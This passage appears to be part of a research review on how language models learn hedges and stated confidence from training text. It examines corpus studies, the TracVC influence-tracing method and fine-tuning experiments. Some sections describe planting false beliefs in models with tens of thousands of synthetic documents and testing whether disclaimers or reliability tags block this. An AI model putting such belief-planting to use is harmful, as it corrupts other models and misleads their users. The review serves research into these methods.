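Zhou and colleagues read 100 samples of two expressions and sorted them by purpose. In questions, writers used "I'm sure" 34 times to admit ignorance or show that they belonged to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and 22 times to narrow down the problem. In answers, they used "I think" 25 times to instruct or correct someone politely, as in "I think you meant to write...". A model that treated these expressions as measures of the writer's knowledge would get both cases backwards, because the person who is sure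 the error is simple doesn't know what it is, and the person who writes "I think you meant" often knows what the other person meant.

Numerical expressions of confidence are no more literal than verbal hedges. Zhou and colleagues sampled 100 uses of "100%", excluding computer code. Of these, 44 came with a negation, and half of those expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three expressed complete certainty.

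People hedge for social reasons as well as to express uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues review studies in which people hedge more when they address someone of higher status, such as a manager or a teacher, and when the consequences are serious. Hedging also limits the damage to a speaker's credibility if the claim turns out to be wrong. Listeners partly allow for this. They take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. Some hedges have little to do with belief. The "probably" in the title of Katerenchuk and Levitan's (2024) paper on hedge detection, *You should probably read this*, softens a piece of advice.

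How much writers hedge, and why, also depends on genre. Crime reporters write "allegedly" and "according to" by convention, and *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) found that such words strongly influence whether readers think a suspect is guilty. The same paper cites evidence that hedges make witnesses less credible but journalists and scientists more trustworthy, so journalists and scientists have a reason to hedge that witnesses lack. In one standard collection of labeled sentences, 17% of those from biomedical articles and 23% of those from Wikipedia were labeled uncertain, according to *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012). Academic hedging also varies by field and language. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) cites a study of applied linguistics articles that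 found more hedging in German than in Chinese, and a study of Slovenian doctoral theses that found adverbs of uncertainty were more common in the social sciences and humanities than in the natural sciences.

A model can learn all of these patterns from the text alone, without using its own uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues found some sign that this happens. The markers that were most frequent in several text collections also tended to be the most frequent in commercial models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. They say they don't know whether the models were trained on those collections. Any fluent English writer would also use common markers more often than rare ones, so the correlation is little evidence of when the models hedge.

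### Whether hedged claims are more often wrong

Hedges could serve all these social purposes and still express doubt. Testing this would require checking hedged and plain claims against the facts. No study seems to have done this for general web text, genre by genre. The nearest evidence comes from settings where researchers could compare what people wrote or said with a record of what was true.

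*Memory accuracy, suggestibility and credibility in investigative interviews* summarizes research in which eyewitnesses used fewer hedges, fillers and pauses when expressing accurate memories than inaccurate ones. The likely reason is that memories that take effort to retrieve produce more of all three and are more often wrong. Unlike most web authors, witnesses also can't choose which questions to address.

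In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied 55,099 written justifications from Good Judgment Open, a site where people estimate the probability of political events. They ranked 2,284 forecasters by accuracy, adjusting for question difficulty, and compared the top 500 with the bottom 500. The better forecasters wrote a larger share of uncertain sentences and were more associated with phrases such as "it is likely", while "it will be" was more typical of the weaker group.

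Zong and colleagues then found that financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings were more accurate when they contained less hedging, after controlling for differences between analysts and between companies. So people who hedge more may be better forecasters overall, while their more hedged forecasts may be less accurate than their others. The two results come from different kinds of forecasting, and it's unclear whether both would hold in either one. If they did, the combined text used to train a model would contain hedges both in the most reliable writers' work and on those writers' least reliable claims.

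The largest sample is *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of step-by-step clinical readings of chest X-rays. Hedges appeared in 44.2% of the readings of good images and 84.1% of the readings of poor ones, so hedging reflected a real source of doubt. But it was a poor guide to whether a reading matched the original radiology report. 23.0% of all readings were confident and disagreed with the report, and 22.7% were hedged and agreed with it.

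Since about 61% of the readings contained a hedge, these figures imply that confident readings agreed with the report about 42% of the time and hedged readings about 37%. The difference is only about five points, even though expressing doubt accurately is part of the job. The original report can also be wrong, and disagreements between experts may hide some of the difference in accuracy between confident and hedged readings.

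### What happens when a prompt supplies the marker

Zhou and colleagues also tested how markers affect a model's answers. They wrote fifty templates, such as "I think it's" and "I'm certain it's", and placed each one after a question for the model to complete. They used 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (based on Google searches) and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, plus 53 from a list of countries and their capitals. They mainly tested the largest version of GPT-3, in February 2023.

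Average accuracy was 47% after hedges and 40% after boosters. On TriviaQA, 42% of answers were right after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Stated percentages didn't match accuracy either, since only 57% of answers were right after "I'm 90% sure it's". Accuracy usually peaked when the prompt claimed between 70% and 90% certainty, and fell at 100%.

Boosters did not raise GPT-3's accuracy, as they should have if the model had treated them as a sign that the speaker knew the answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model was imitating how people use these phrases. In the Pile, expressions of certainty often come from people asking questions and expressions of uncertainty from people answering them, so a model that imitates what usually follows "I think it's" will write like someone who has an answer. A simpler explanation, that some templates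 were just odd English, has little support, because the predictability of a template's wording had almost no correlation with accuracy.

The results only partly fit this explanation. Most of the drop in accuracy came from factive verbs, such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. "We realize it's" cut accuracy on capitals to 14%, while many other templates gave perfect accuracy. This fits the corpus counts, because "I know", the one booster that is much more common in questions than in answers, also contains a factive verb. "It must be" is more common in answers, and it gave the best accuracy of any marker on the *Jeopardy!* questions. But "I am 100% sure it's" was among the ten best templates across six models and all four question sets, although people rarely use "100%" to claim full certainty. On most of the question sets, the plain question with no marker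 did at least as well as nearly every template.

GPT-3 also seems to have treated hedges partly as signs of uncertainty. After a hedge, it spread its probability slightly more evenly over the alternatives to its leading answer. Imitating only the roles of asker and answerer would not obviously produce this effect.

The experiment is weak evidence about the hedges a model writes on its own, because the researchers chose where each marker went. They measured how a marker changes the answer, but faithful hedging depends on when the model produces one. A hedge can raise accuracy and still mark the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gets 80% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right, and a hedge in the prompt raises both figures by five points. If the model hedges only the hard questions on its own, 25% of its hedged answers will be right, compared with 80% of its plain ones.

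In a small follow-up, Zhou and colleagues let GPT-3 place the markers. The prompt contained about fifty worked examples, with a hedge wherever the model had given the right answer a probability below 0.5. On 100 new TriviaQA questions, 74% of the hedged answers and 83% of the plain ones were right. When the examples used boosters for high probabilities instead, accuracy was 80% with a booster and 79% without. So GPT-3 learned to hedge answers that were somewhat less likely to be right, but it learned nothing useful about boosters. Because the examples showed it the rule, these results are little evidence of how it would use markers after pretraining alone.

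These models are now old, and the effect was already shrinking by GPT-4, which was 82% accurate after hedges and 79% after boosters. The corpus counts also come only from Stack Exchange, a network of sites where people either ask or answer questions, and few other kinds of text divide their authors so clearly. Training on encyclopedias, novels and news could teach a model quite different associations, and nobody has shown that the Stack Exchange text caused GPT-3's behavior.

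### Reading a phrase and writing one

Larger language models now seem to know what hedges mean, so if they use them badly, the cause is probably something else. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was. They tested 14 expressions of uncertainty and asked ten models the same kind of question. Seven of the models matched the most common human answers better than the average person did.

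Belem and colleagues note that the available instruction and feedback datasets contain no similar tasks, so it is unclear where models acquired this ability. Pretraining is the natural candidate, though nobody has tested this directly. Pretraining text contains many uncertainty phrases near numbers or near stronger or weaker phrases. A model can learn the order of "unlikely", "possible" and "likely" from these, even if the writers were wrong about the world.

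Newer models still don't interpret every phrase as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the probabilities that 19 models assigned to 11 phrases with norms from 20 human studies. On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people but gave most of them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that models interpret "possible" as less uncertain than people do. If a model writes "possible" when its internal probability is 51%, a typical reader will think the model is less confident than it is.

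Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models use probability phrases consistently. They gave a model a probability, asked for a matching phrase, and later asked what probability that phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse than that. The best models therefore match phrases to probabilities fairly consistently, but in this test the prompt supplied the probability. When a model answers a question by itself, it has to get the probability from its own uncertainty, and using phrases consistently doesn't ensure that it will.

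Belem and colleagues asked models to estimate a speaker's confidence in a hedged statement, regardless of whether the statement was true. Six of the best models still gave estimates that averaged 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger difference than among people. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. Models' own beliefs evidently affect how they interpret uncertainty phrases, which is a mistake in this task. The experiment doesn't show whether those beliefs affect the phrases models choose for their own answers in the same way.

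### What a corpus would need

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a hedge reveals about the truth of a claim:

$$\frac{P(\text{false}\mid\text{hedge})}{P(\text{true}\mid\text{hedge})}=\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}\times\frac{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{false})}{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{true})}.$$

How much a hedge signals depends on the rate at which writers hedge false claims divided by the rate at which they hedge true ones. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and a hedge gives no information about whether a claim is true. Suppose 10% of the claims in a corpus are false, and doubt leads writers to hedge 40% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. The ratio is 8, and 47% of the hedged claims are false. Now suppose writers also hedge, out of politeness, a quarter of the claims they had left unhedged, both true and false. They then hedge 55% of the false claims and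 29% of the true ones, so the ratio falls to 1.9 and only 18% of the hedged claims are false.

Polite hedges do less harm if the model can recognize them. "I think you meant to write" looks different from "I think it was 1843", and a model that separates the two can still learn from the second. The corpus needs a fraction well above 1 among similar claims on the same topic and in the same genre. Ideally, the fraction should also be well above 1 among claims by the same author, because otherwise the model may learn only that careful people hedge, as the better forecasters did.

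A language model can learn when a hedge is warranted only if the text also contains some trace of what caused the doubt. A clinician who hedges because an X-ray is blurred has a good reason, but a model that sees only the report can't learn when that reason applies. For the model's hedges to be faithful, authors' doubts would have to coincide with its own uncertainty.

The phrases also need a reasonably stable meaning. Even in radiology, experts disagree about the probabilities that phrases express, and "probably pneumonia" conveys a different certainty when "given patient history" follows it, according to *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025). *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats each phrase as a distribution of probabilities instead of a single number. Its method compares the phrases with whether the condition was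 present, and could in principle work for any text whose claims someone has checked.

Stack Exchange would allow a rough first test, since readers vote on answers and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Researchers could pair answers by the same author to questions on the same topic, one with "I think" and one without, and compare their votes and how often they were accepted. Votes are an imperfect measure of correctness, and readers may reward a confident tone, so it would be best to check a sample of the answers by hand, for instance by running the code they recommend.

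## Does stated confidence trace back to the subject or to confidence phrases?

Counting hedges in a corpus shows only what a model could have learned from it. To investigate what the model did learn, researchers can estimate which training texts made a given output more likely, a method called influence estimation. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) applied this method to confidence that a model states as a number in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. Suppose a model gives "Blaxploitation" as the genre of the film *Foxy Brown* and puts its confidence at 0.9. That number might be influenced more by texts about the film or by texts in which somebody states a confidence between 0 and 1. Xia and colleagues found one model in which the texts stating confidence seemed to matter more, and concluded that language models may learn to sound confident without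 learning when confidence is justified.

### How TracVC works

Their method is called TracVC, for "Tracing Verbalized Confidence". The researchers ask a model a question and tell it to give only the answer. They then ask for the probability that the answer is correct, as a number between 0.0 and 1.0. The resulting record contains the question $q$, the answer $a$, the request $p$ for a probability, and the stated confidence $c$.

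Next, Xia and colleagues search the training data twice. One search uses the words of the question and answer and returns ten subject texts. The other uses the words of the request and the stated number and returns ten confidence texts. Both use BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The researchers search the pretraining and post-training data separately.

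The last step estimates how much each text matters. The gradient of a loss lists, for every weight in the model, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training on a text $d$ moves the weights a small step $\eta$ against the gradient of its loss, so the loss on another text $z$ changes by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(d)\cdot\nabla\ell(z).$$

If the product of the two gradients is positive, training on $d$ makes $z$ more probable. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built a method called TracIn on this idea, which adds up such products over copies of the model saved during training. TracVC uses one copy, the finished model, and replaces the product with the cosine similarity:

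$$\psi(d)=\frac{\nabla\ell(d)\cdot\nabla\ell(q,a,p,c)}{\|\nabla\ell(d)\|\;\|\nabla\ell(q,a,p,c)\|}.$$

Dividing by the lengths of the gradients keeps the score between −1 and 1. It also stops texts with unusually large gradients from dominating, which *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes as a weakness of the plain product.

For each question, Xia and colleagues compare every subject text with every confidence text, which makes 100 comparisons per corpus. Their content-over-confidence ratio is

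$$\mathrm{ccr}=\frac{\text{comparisons in which the subject text scores higher}}{\text{comparisons in which the confidence text scores higher}},$$

counted over all questions. Leaving ties aside, a ratio of $r$ means that subject texts win a share $r/(1+r)$ of the comparisons. A ratio of 0.75 sounds lopsided, but it means that they win 43%.

### What Xia and colleagues found

The study tested eleven models, chosen because at least part of their training data is public. Eight are versions of OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and three are versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The questions were 1,000 each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA, and 817 from TruthfulQA. The ratios over all questions for the three main OLMo models are below, with the subject texts' share of wins in brackets.

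| Model | Pretraining texts | Post-training texts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 (43%) | 0.80 (44%) | 0.78 (44%) |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 (53%) | 1.72 (63%) | 1.42 (59%) |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 (53%) | 1.22 (55%) | 1.16 (54%) |

The 13-billion-parameter model scored below 1 on all five question sets, while the two smaller models scored above 1 on nearly all of them. Stated confidence therefore traces back more to the subject in two of the three models, and the paper's main conclusion depends mostly on the largest. On pretraining texts, which matter most here, the smaller models' results are close to an even split between subject and confidence phrases. OLMo2-7B shows the clearest link to the subject, but that link comes mainly from post-training data.

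Later stages of post-training raised the ratio in some models and not in others, but they generally did not move it from one side of 1 to the other. Xia and colleagues take this as a hint that pretraining determines whether a model's ratio is above or below 1. However, all eleven models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example replies. Because the comparison included no base model, fine-tuning could explain the results equally well.

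The two OLMo 2 models make the hint harder to accept. Their ratios fall on opposite sides of 1, although Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) report in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that both were pretrained on the same mixture of text. The content of that text therefore can't explain the difference. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but the larger model also had a peak learning rate three times as high and, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), was trained for 1.2 passes through the mixture instead of one. With only one model of the larger size, we can't tell these possible causes apart.

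### Shared words

BM25 finds texts that share words with the query, even if they are about something else. Xia's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, which includes the TracVC work, prints the top-scoring texts for OLMo2-13B on two questions. When the model named John Anglin as the person who escaped from Alcatraz, the top pretraining text was documentation for speech-recognition software that describes a confidence value between 0.0 and 1.0. Xia and colleagues worry about this sort of text, but this one scored only 0.011.

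The top post-training text for the same question counted as a subject text and scored 0.029. It was a grammar exercise built on a sentence about the book *Alcatraz Versus the Evil Librarians*, and it contained nothing about a prison escape. For the *Foxy Brown* question, the top post-training text came from the confidence set. It was a reply about computer code that changes the frequency of a sound, and it doesn't appear to be about anyone's confidence. Which set the top text comes from is therefore weak evidence of whether stated confidence traces back to the subject or to confidence phrases.

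The confidence set is also much less varied than 4,817 questions would suggest. The request for a probability is worded the same way every time and only the stated number changes, so the second search must return much the same texts from one question to the next. If a model states only ten different numbers, the confidence set can contain at most 100 distinct pretraining texts, compared with up to 48,170 in the subject set. A few odd documents could then shift the ratio on all five question sets. Xia and colleagues used only one wording of the request, so it's unclear how much the results depend on that wording.

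Restricting the candidates to texts with shared words may also leave out the most influential ones. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 160 billion tokens of a pretraining corpus for texts that influenced an 8-billion-parameter model's factual answers. BM25 was better than their gradient method at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages it found had less effect on the model. Many of the influential texts didn't state the fact but supported general expectations, such as which names are common. They also found that influential texts were more likely to state the fact as models grew. If stated confidence worked the same way, the 13-billion-parameter model should have been the one that favored the subject.

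### What the gradient score responds to

Xia and colleagues recomputed every ratio with the stated number left out of the record. On pretraining texts, the ratio went from 0.75 to 0.74 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.12 to 1.15 for OLMo2-7B, and stayed at 1.11 for OLMo-7B. They read this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the score depends little on the stated number. The score can be computed without the number, so the loss must also cover other parts of the record, and "0.9" is only a few tokens among dozens. A text can therefore score high because it makes the request more predictable, whatever its effect on the number.

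Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the gradient for a query only from the tokens of the answer. Their gradient scores were still too high for texts that merely resembled the prompt's template, so they added a correction. TracVC has no such correction, and its request for a probability is a template repeated in every record, so some of the apparent influence of confidence texts may be an artifact. The artifact can't explain the whole result, because the smaller models had the same template and their stated confidence still traced more to texts about the subject.

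Shared words affect the score as well as the search. Xia and colleagues compute gradients only for the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token where it enters the model. They follow Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), whose *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* shows that for these weights the product of two gradients is a sum over the words that occur in both texts. Each word's gradient passes through all the higher layers and so depends on context, which makes the score more than a count of shared words. On three text-classification tasks, it predicted the effect of deleting training examples much better than scores from the last layer did. Those results don't show whether it works as well for a number generated by a large language model. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, found that a chosen subset of gradient components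 did better in a retrieval task than the full gradient, so the choice of weights evidently matters.

Using only the finished model is another shortcut. Yeh and colleagues call the sum over saved copies crucial to TracIn, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that even using only some of the copies may make the estimate less accurate. The theory behind TracIn also assumes that a model trains on one text at a time with the simplest form of gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. OLMo2-13B, for example, trained on 2,048 passages at every step. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that individual scores are noisy and sometimes predict the effect of retraining poorly, so they count wins over many texts.

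But the result for the 13-billion-parameter model depends on how one summarizes the scores. On more than half the questions, its highest-scoring text was a confidence text from the pretraining corpus, which agrees with the ratio. The ten subject texts, though, tended to have a higher mean score than the ten confidence texts, which contradicts it. Xia and colleagues note the contradiction and prefer the ratio because extreme scores affect it less.

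Such a conflict can easily arise. Suppose four subject texts score 0.20 and six score 0.01, while all ten confidence texts score 0.05. The subject texts have the higher mean, 0.086 against 0.05, but they win only 40 of the 100 comparisons, for a ratio of 0.67. The ratio counts narrow and wide wins equally, so it shows which set wins more often, not which has more total influence. OLMo-7B's results also conflict, because its top text was usually a confidence text even though its ratio is above 1.

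### The index does not match the models

Xia and colleagues searched the pretraining data with a public index from the project behind *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). The index covers version 1.7 of Dolma, an Ai2 corpus, which they list as the pretraining data for all the OLMo models they tested. This is mostly wrong for OLMo 2. According to Walsh and colleagues, the OLMo 2 mixture has 3.90 trillion tokens, of which 3.71 trillion are web pages from a different collection, DCLM-Baseline. The academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedia text that the mixture shares with Dolma come to about 107 billion tokens, less than 3%. *OLMoE* (2024), a paper on an earlier Ai2 model, had already compared this mixture with Dolma 1.7 as an alternative dataset.

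The two corpora probably share some web pages, so some of the retrieved texts will have been in the models' training data. But Dolma 1.7 contains about 80 billion tokens from Reddit and 20 billion from Stack Exchange, and neither site was a separate source for OLMo 2's main pretraining stage, though a small Stack Exchange collection was added later. Discussion sites probably contain many statements about how sure people are, so the mismatch could well affect the confidence set.

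The index doesn't quite match the oldest model's training data either. Ai2's *Dolma* (2024), the corpus's documentation, states that the original OLMo-7B used a sample of version 1.5, and that version 1.7 was for a later model, OLMo-7B-v1.7. The model in the TracVC experiments appears, from its name, to be the original.

A gradient can be computed for any text, whether or not the model trained on it, so the pretraining ratios show how the models would respond to texts like these, not which texts shaped them. The post-training ratios are more reliable because Xia and colleagues indexed that data themselves. They fall on the same sides of 1 as the pretraining ratios, but they don't measure what a model learned in pretraining.

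### A confidence statement needs a format

Suppose better measurements confirmed that confidence texts have more influence than subject texts. The model could still be well calibrated. It has to learn somewhere that a request for a probability calls for a number such as 0.8, and pages about *Foxy Brown* don't teach that. The probability of stating 0.8 is a product of two factors:

$$P(0.8\mid q,a,p)=P(\text{a number from 0 to 1}\mid q,a,p)\times P(0.8\mid \text{a number from 0 to 1},\,q,a,p).$$

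The first factor is the format, and the second is the choice of number. Once a model replies in the right format, its calibration depends only on the number it chooses. A perfectly calibrated model and a model that always states 0.9 may both have learned the format from software documentation, and TracVC could give them the same ratio. Even the model that always states 0.9 could have a high ratio, simply because subject texts make the words of the question and answer more predictable.

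The format of a stated confidence and the number in it may well have different origins. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* concludes from experiments on the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B that these models work out a confidence while producing the answer and retrieve it when asked. A number produced this way depends on the answer, even if the model learned how to write it down from texts unrelated to the subject.

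Xia and colleagues compared the ratio with accuracy and found a moderate but statistically insignificant correlation across question sets. Only OLMo2-13B had a clearly higher ratio on questions it answered correctly. They suggest that the model had seen relevant texts in training and drew on them. Alternatively, a right answer may improve the search, because the question and the right answer often occur together in real documents, though this should have happened with the smaller models too. Neither comparison involves calibration, so it remains unknown whether models with higher ratios state better-calibrated probabilities.

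The results may also not carry over to hedges. People often write "I think" but rarely rate their own answers from 0.0 to 1.0, so a model has far more examples of when writers hedge than of when they would give a rating like 0.8.

### Deleting texts and training again

No later study seems to have traced stated confidence with another influence method, and Xia describes the work as an initial step. Retraining would give much stronger evidence than gradients. Yeh and colleagues test influence scores by removing the highest-scoring examples, retraining the model several times and measuring how its predictions change. Researchers could do the same for stated confidence with small models, comparing the results with a control model retrained after removing an equal amount of random text.

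Researchers could first remove from the training data any text that states a numerical confidence, then retrain the model. The retrained model might no longer reply in the right format, but a few examples in the prompt might fix this. If its confidence numbers then separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before, the deleted texts had taught the original model only the format. If they no longer did, the texts had also taught the original model something about when to be confident.

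Removing texts about the subject from the training data would test more directly whether stated confidence depends on knowledge. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and states an average confidence of 0.8. Researchers then remove every passage that supports the answers and retrain the model, and its accuracy falls to 20%. If stated confidence depends on knowledge, it should fall sharply too. If it stays near 0.8, it depends on some other cue, such as the topic or the form of the question.

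Retraining a model the size of OLMo2-7B would take about 4 trillion tokens for every deletion. Chang and colleagues use a check that takes far less compute, which they call a tail-patch. They give the finished model one extra training step on a retrieved text and measure how much the probability of the target output changes. For stated confidence, the useful measure would be the probability of "0.9" relative to that of "0.5". Both numbers have the same format, so a text that affected only the format would raise them about equally. A text that supports the model's answer should shift probability toward "0.9", and one that contradicts it, toward "0.5".

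## What happens when the certainty of training text is varied on purpose?

Removing texts from a corpus also removes the facts in them. To isolate the effect of hedging, researchers could keep every fact and change only how certain the writers sound. They could make four versions of the corpus: the original, one without hedges, one with extra hedges, and one with the original number of hedges moved to random claims. After pretraining a model on each version, they would ask every model the same questions and record the internal probability of each answer and the confidence its wording expresses. The version with moved hedges matters most because it has as many hedges as the original. If the hedging of the model trained on the original text matches its internal probabilities better, the reason must be which claims the writers hedged.

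Nobody seems to have published an experiment that deliberately varies the certainty of training text, either in pretraining from scratch or in continued pretraining, which resumes next-token training on an existing model. Researchers have instead put disclaimers on false documents, changed the apparent source of a claim, attached arbitrary tags to statements, and given models a special token for ignorance. They mostly measured whether a model repeated a claim or withheld an answer, not whether its wording matched its internal probability.

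Suppose a model is trained on a hedged document, which says that a battle "may have taken place in 1304". This could raise the model's internal probability for 1304 by less than a plain statement would, or it could raise the probability just as much and teach the model to write "may have" whenever the battle comes up.

Suppose training on plain text would bring the model's internal probability for the correct date to 0.9. If the hedge changes only how strongly the model learns the fact, the model might end at 0.6 and give the date without a hedge. If the hedge changes only the model's wording, the probability still reaches 0.9, but the model hedges anyway. The wording is unfaithful to the internal probability in both cases. In this example, hedged text leads to faithful hedging only if it both lowers the probability and makes the model hedge.

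### Documents that carry a disclaimer

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how firmly a model adopts a false claim from documents written to support it. They chose 24 claims, from news about a golfer that could have been true to the "egregious" claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture, using a next-token loss like the one in pretraining. Another model judged whether the trained model's answers matched the false claim or the truth.

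A language model revised the documents in four ways to test whether credibility mattered. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. The trained model took up the claims about equally in all three. The fourth version replaced technical language with everyday words, which lowered uptake on some tests, particularly one written in highly technical language. This rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the drop may have little to do with credibility.

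Explicit warnings had little more effect. In one condition, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. In another, the notice also listed which parts were false. Both notices reduced the model's uptake of the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its uptake of the others. When the researchers put such documents in a prompt and asked whether they were trustworthy, the model easily found the notice and called them false, but this ability didn't protect it when it trained on the same text.

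Those tests measured how strongly the model learned the claim. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, examined how a model speaks about a claim by counting the answers that identified it as fictional. The model was Qwen3-8B, and one of the claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Some of the documents came from Mayne and colleagues, who named the problem Negation Neglect. The table gives the share of answers that identified the planted claims as fictional.

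| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without a warning | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings at the start and end | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Documents without a warning, edited gradient | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The warnings produced no visible overall improvement. About 9% of answers described the content as fictional with the warnings, compared with 15% without them. The 30% figure is very uncertain.

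The last row shows that a model can store a claim along with its status as fiction. Penman trained small networks, called Goggles, that alter the gradient while a model learns from documents. The networks were trained to make the model match a copy of itself whose prompt said that the content was fictional. When a model then learned new documents through these networks, it reproduced the details and called them fictional, although the documents carried no warning. So the weights can store the information in a warning, but ordinary next-token training fails to put it there.

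Penman suggests that this may happen because the warning makes up only a few of the tokens. After the warning, the model still has to predict hundreds of tokens that assert the claim, and learning the claim makes all of them easier to predict. A model could in principle learn the claim only as something that follows such warnings. According to Penman, Mayne and colleagues found that such a solution exists but that further training moves the model away from it.

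The warnings in these documents came at the beginning and end, and the text in between stated the claim plainly. A hedge such as "may have taken place in 1304" puts the doubt inside the claim, so a model trained on it has to predict "may have" every time it predicts the date. Hedges could therefore affect a model's wording much more than disclaimers do, though neither experiment tested this.

Hedged wording might also weaken learning, though the evidence is indirect. Slocum and colleagues took poor documents that supported the claim only vaguely and found that revising them to state it more directly raised uptake substantially. Vagueness isn't the same as hedging, but hedged text is often less direct too. If hedges did slow learning in this way, that would not show that the model had treated the writer's doubt as a reason to doubt the claim.

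One instruction completely prevented a model from adopting false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations that began by stating that certain facts were false and ordering it to pretend they were true. When they removed the order, the model no longer gave answers that fitted the false claims. The same kind of order was less effective at the top of a document. The researchers suggest that training on the conversations changes how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers. If so, a cue limits learning when it changes which speaker the model imitates, and "I think" rarely signals a change that large.

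### Tags that proved useful before

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) found that a cue can affect how much a model learns from a statement. The cues were random tags that meant nothing at first. The data covered 4,000 famous people, with most names replaced by aliases such as "xyz". A definition linked an alias to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag. Separate question-and-answer pairs used only the alias, so a question about what "xyz" did might have the answer "Queen".

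The first stage of fine-tuning trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on question-and-answer pairs and on definitions that carried one of two tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the pairs, and those with the unreliable tag never did. The second stage used only new definitions, which were all correct whichever tag they carried.

When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. Because the tags were random strings, this difference had to come from the first stage. The model predicted both kinds of definition equally well during training, but made more use of those with the reliable tag when it answered questions. Ordinary training had changed what the model later learned from new text, although nothing in the procedure was designed to do that. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning.

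The gap grew when the researchers made the tags more reliable in the first stage. With very reliable tags, the model used wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than right ones with the unreliable tag. The gap also grew with model size and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. It appeared only when the word order put the person's name last.

The effect was small in the main test, and one result doesn't fit the pattern. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

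These experiments concern only how strongly the model learns a statement. The answers contained no tags and did not indicate which source a fact came from.

### When a cue changes learning

A cue may change learning only when earlier training has made it predictive, which would explain why a random string mattered and a famous institution did not. In the tag experiment, the first stage taught the model that statements with one tag helped it predict answers elsewhere. The institutions in the synthetic documents may have had no such history. An institution's name can appear beside claims that many other texts repeat and beside claims that none do, so the name may not help the model tell them apart. Very few web pages include a notice that someone planted them to deceive a language model, so pretraining gave the model little chance to learn what such a notice implies.

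Two smaller results fit this explanation. *gabeorosan's shortform* reports informal fine-tuning experiments in which plainly stating that a document was false did little to reduce a model's uptake of its claims. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert deny it, reduced uptake significantly. Pretraining text contains many examples of both, and the events in a novel rarely appear in encyclopedias. Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about planting facts with synthetic documents. When they then planted facts this way, the model learned them just as readily. Evidently, a description of unreliable documents doesn't have the same effect as a cue that has predicted unreliability many times.

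Repetition could also explain the difference. In the synthetic corpora, tens of thousands of documents support one claim, so learning it helps the model predict the rest of the corpus regardless of the notice at the top of each document. In the tag experiment, the model had only a short definition from which to learn each alias. A cue might influence what a model learns only when there is little other evidence. To separate the two explanations, researchers could first train a model on many documents whose disclaimers accurately predict which claims other texts contradict. If the model then still adopted a new, heavily repeated claim with the same disclaimer, repetition would be the better explanation.

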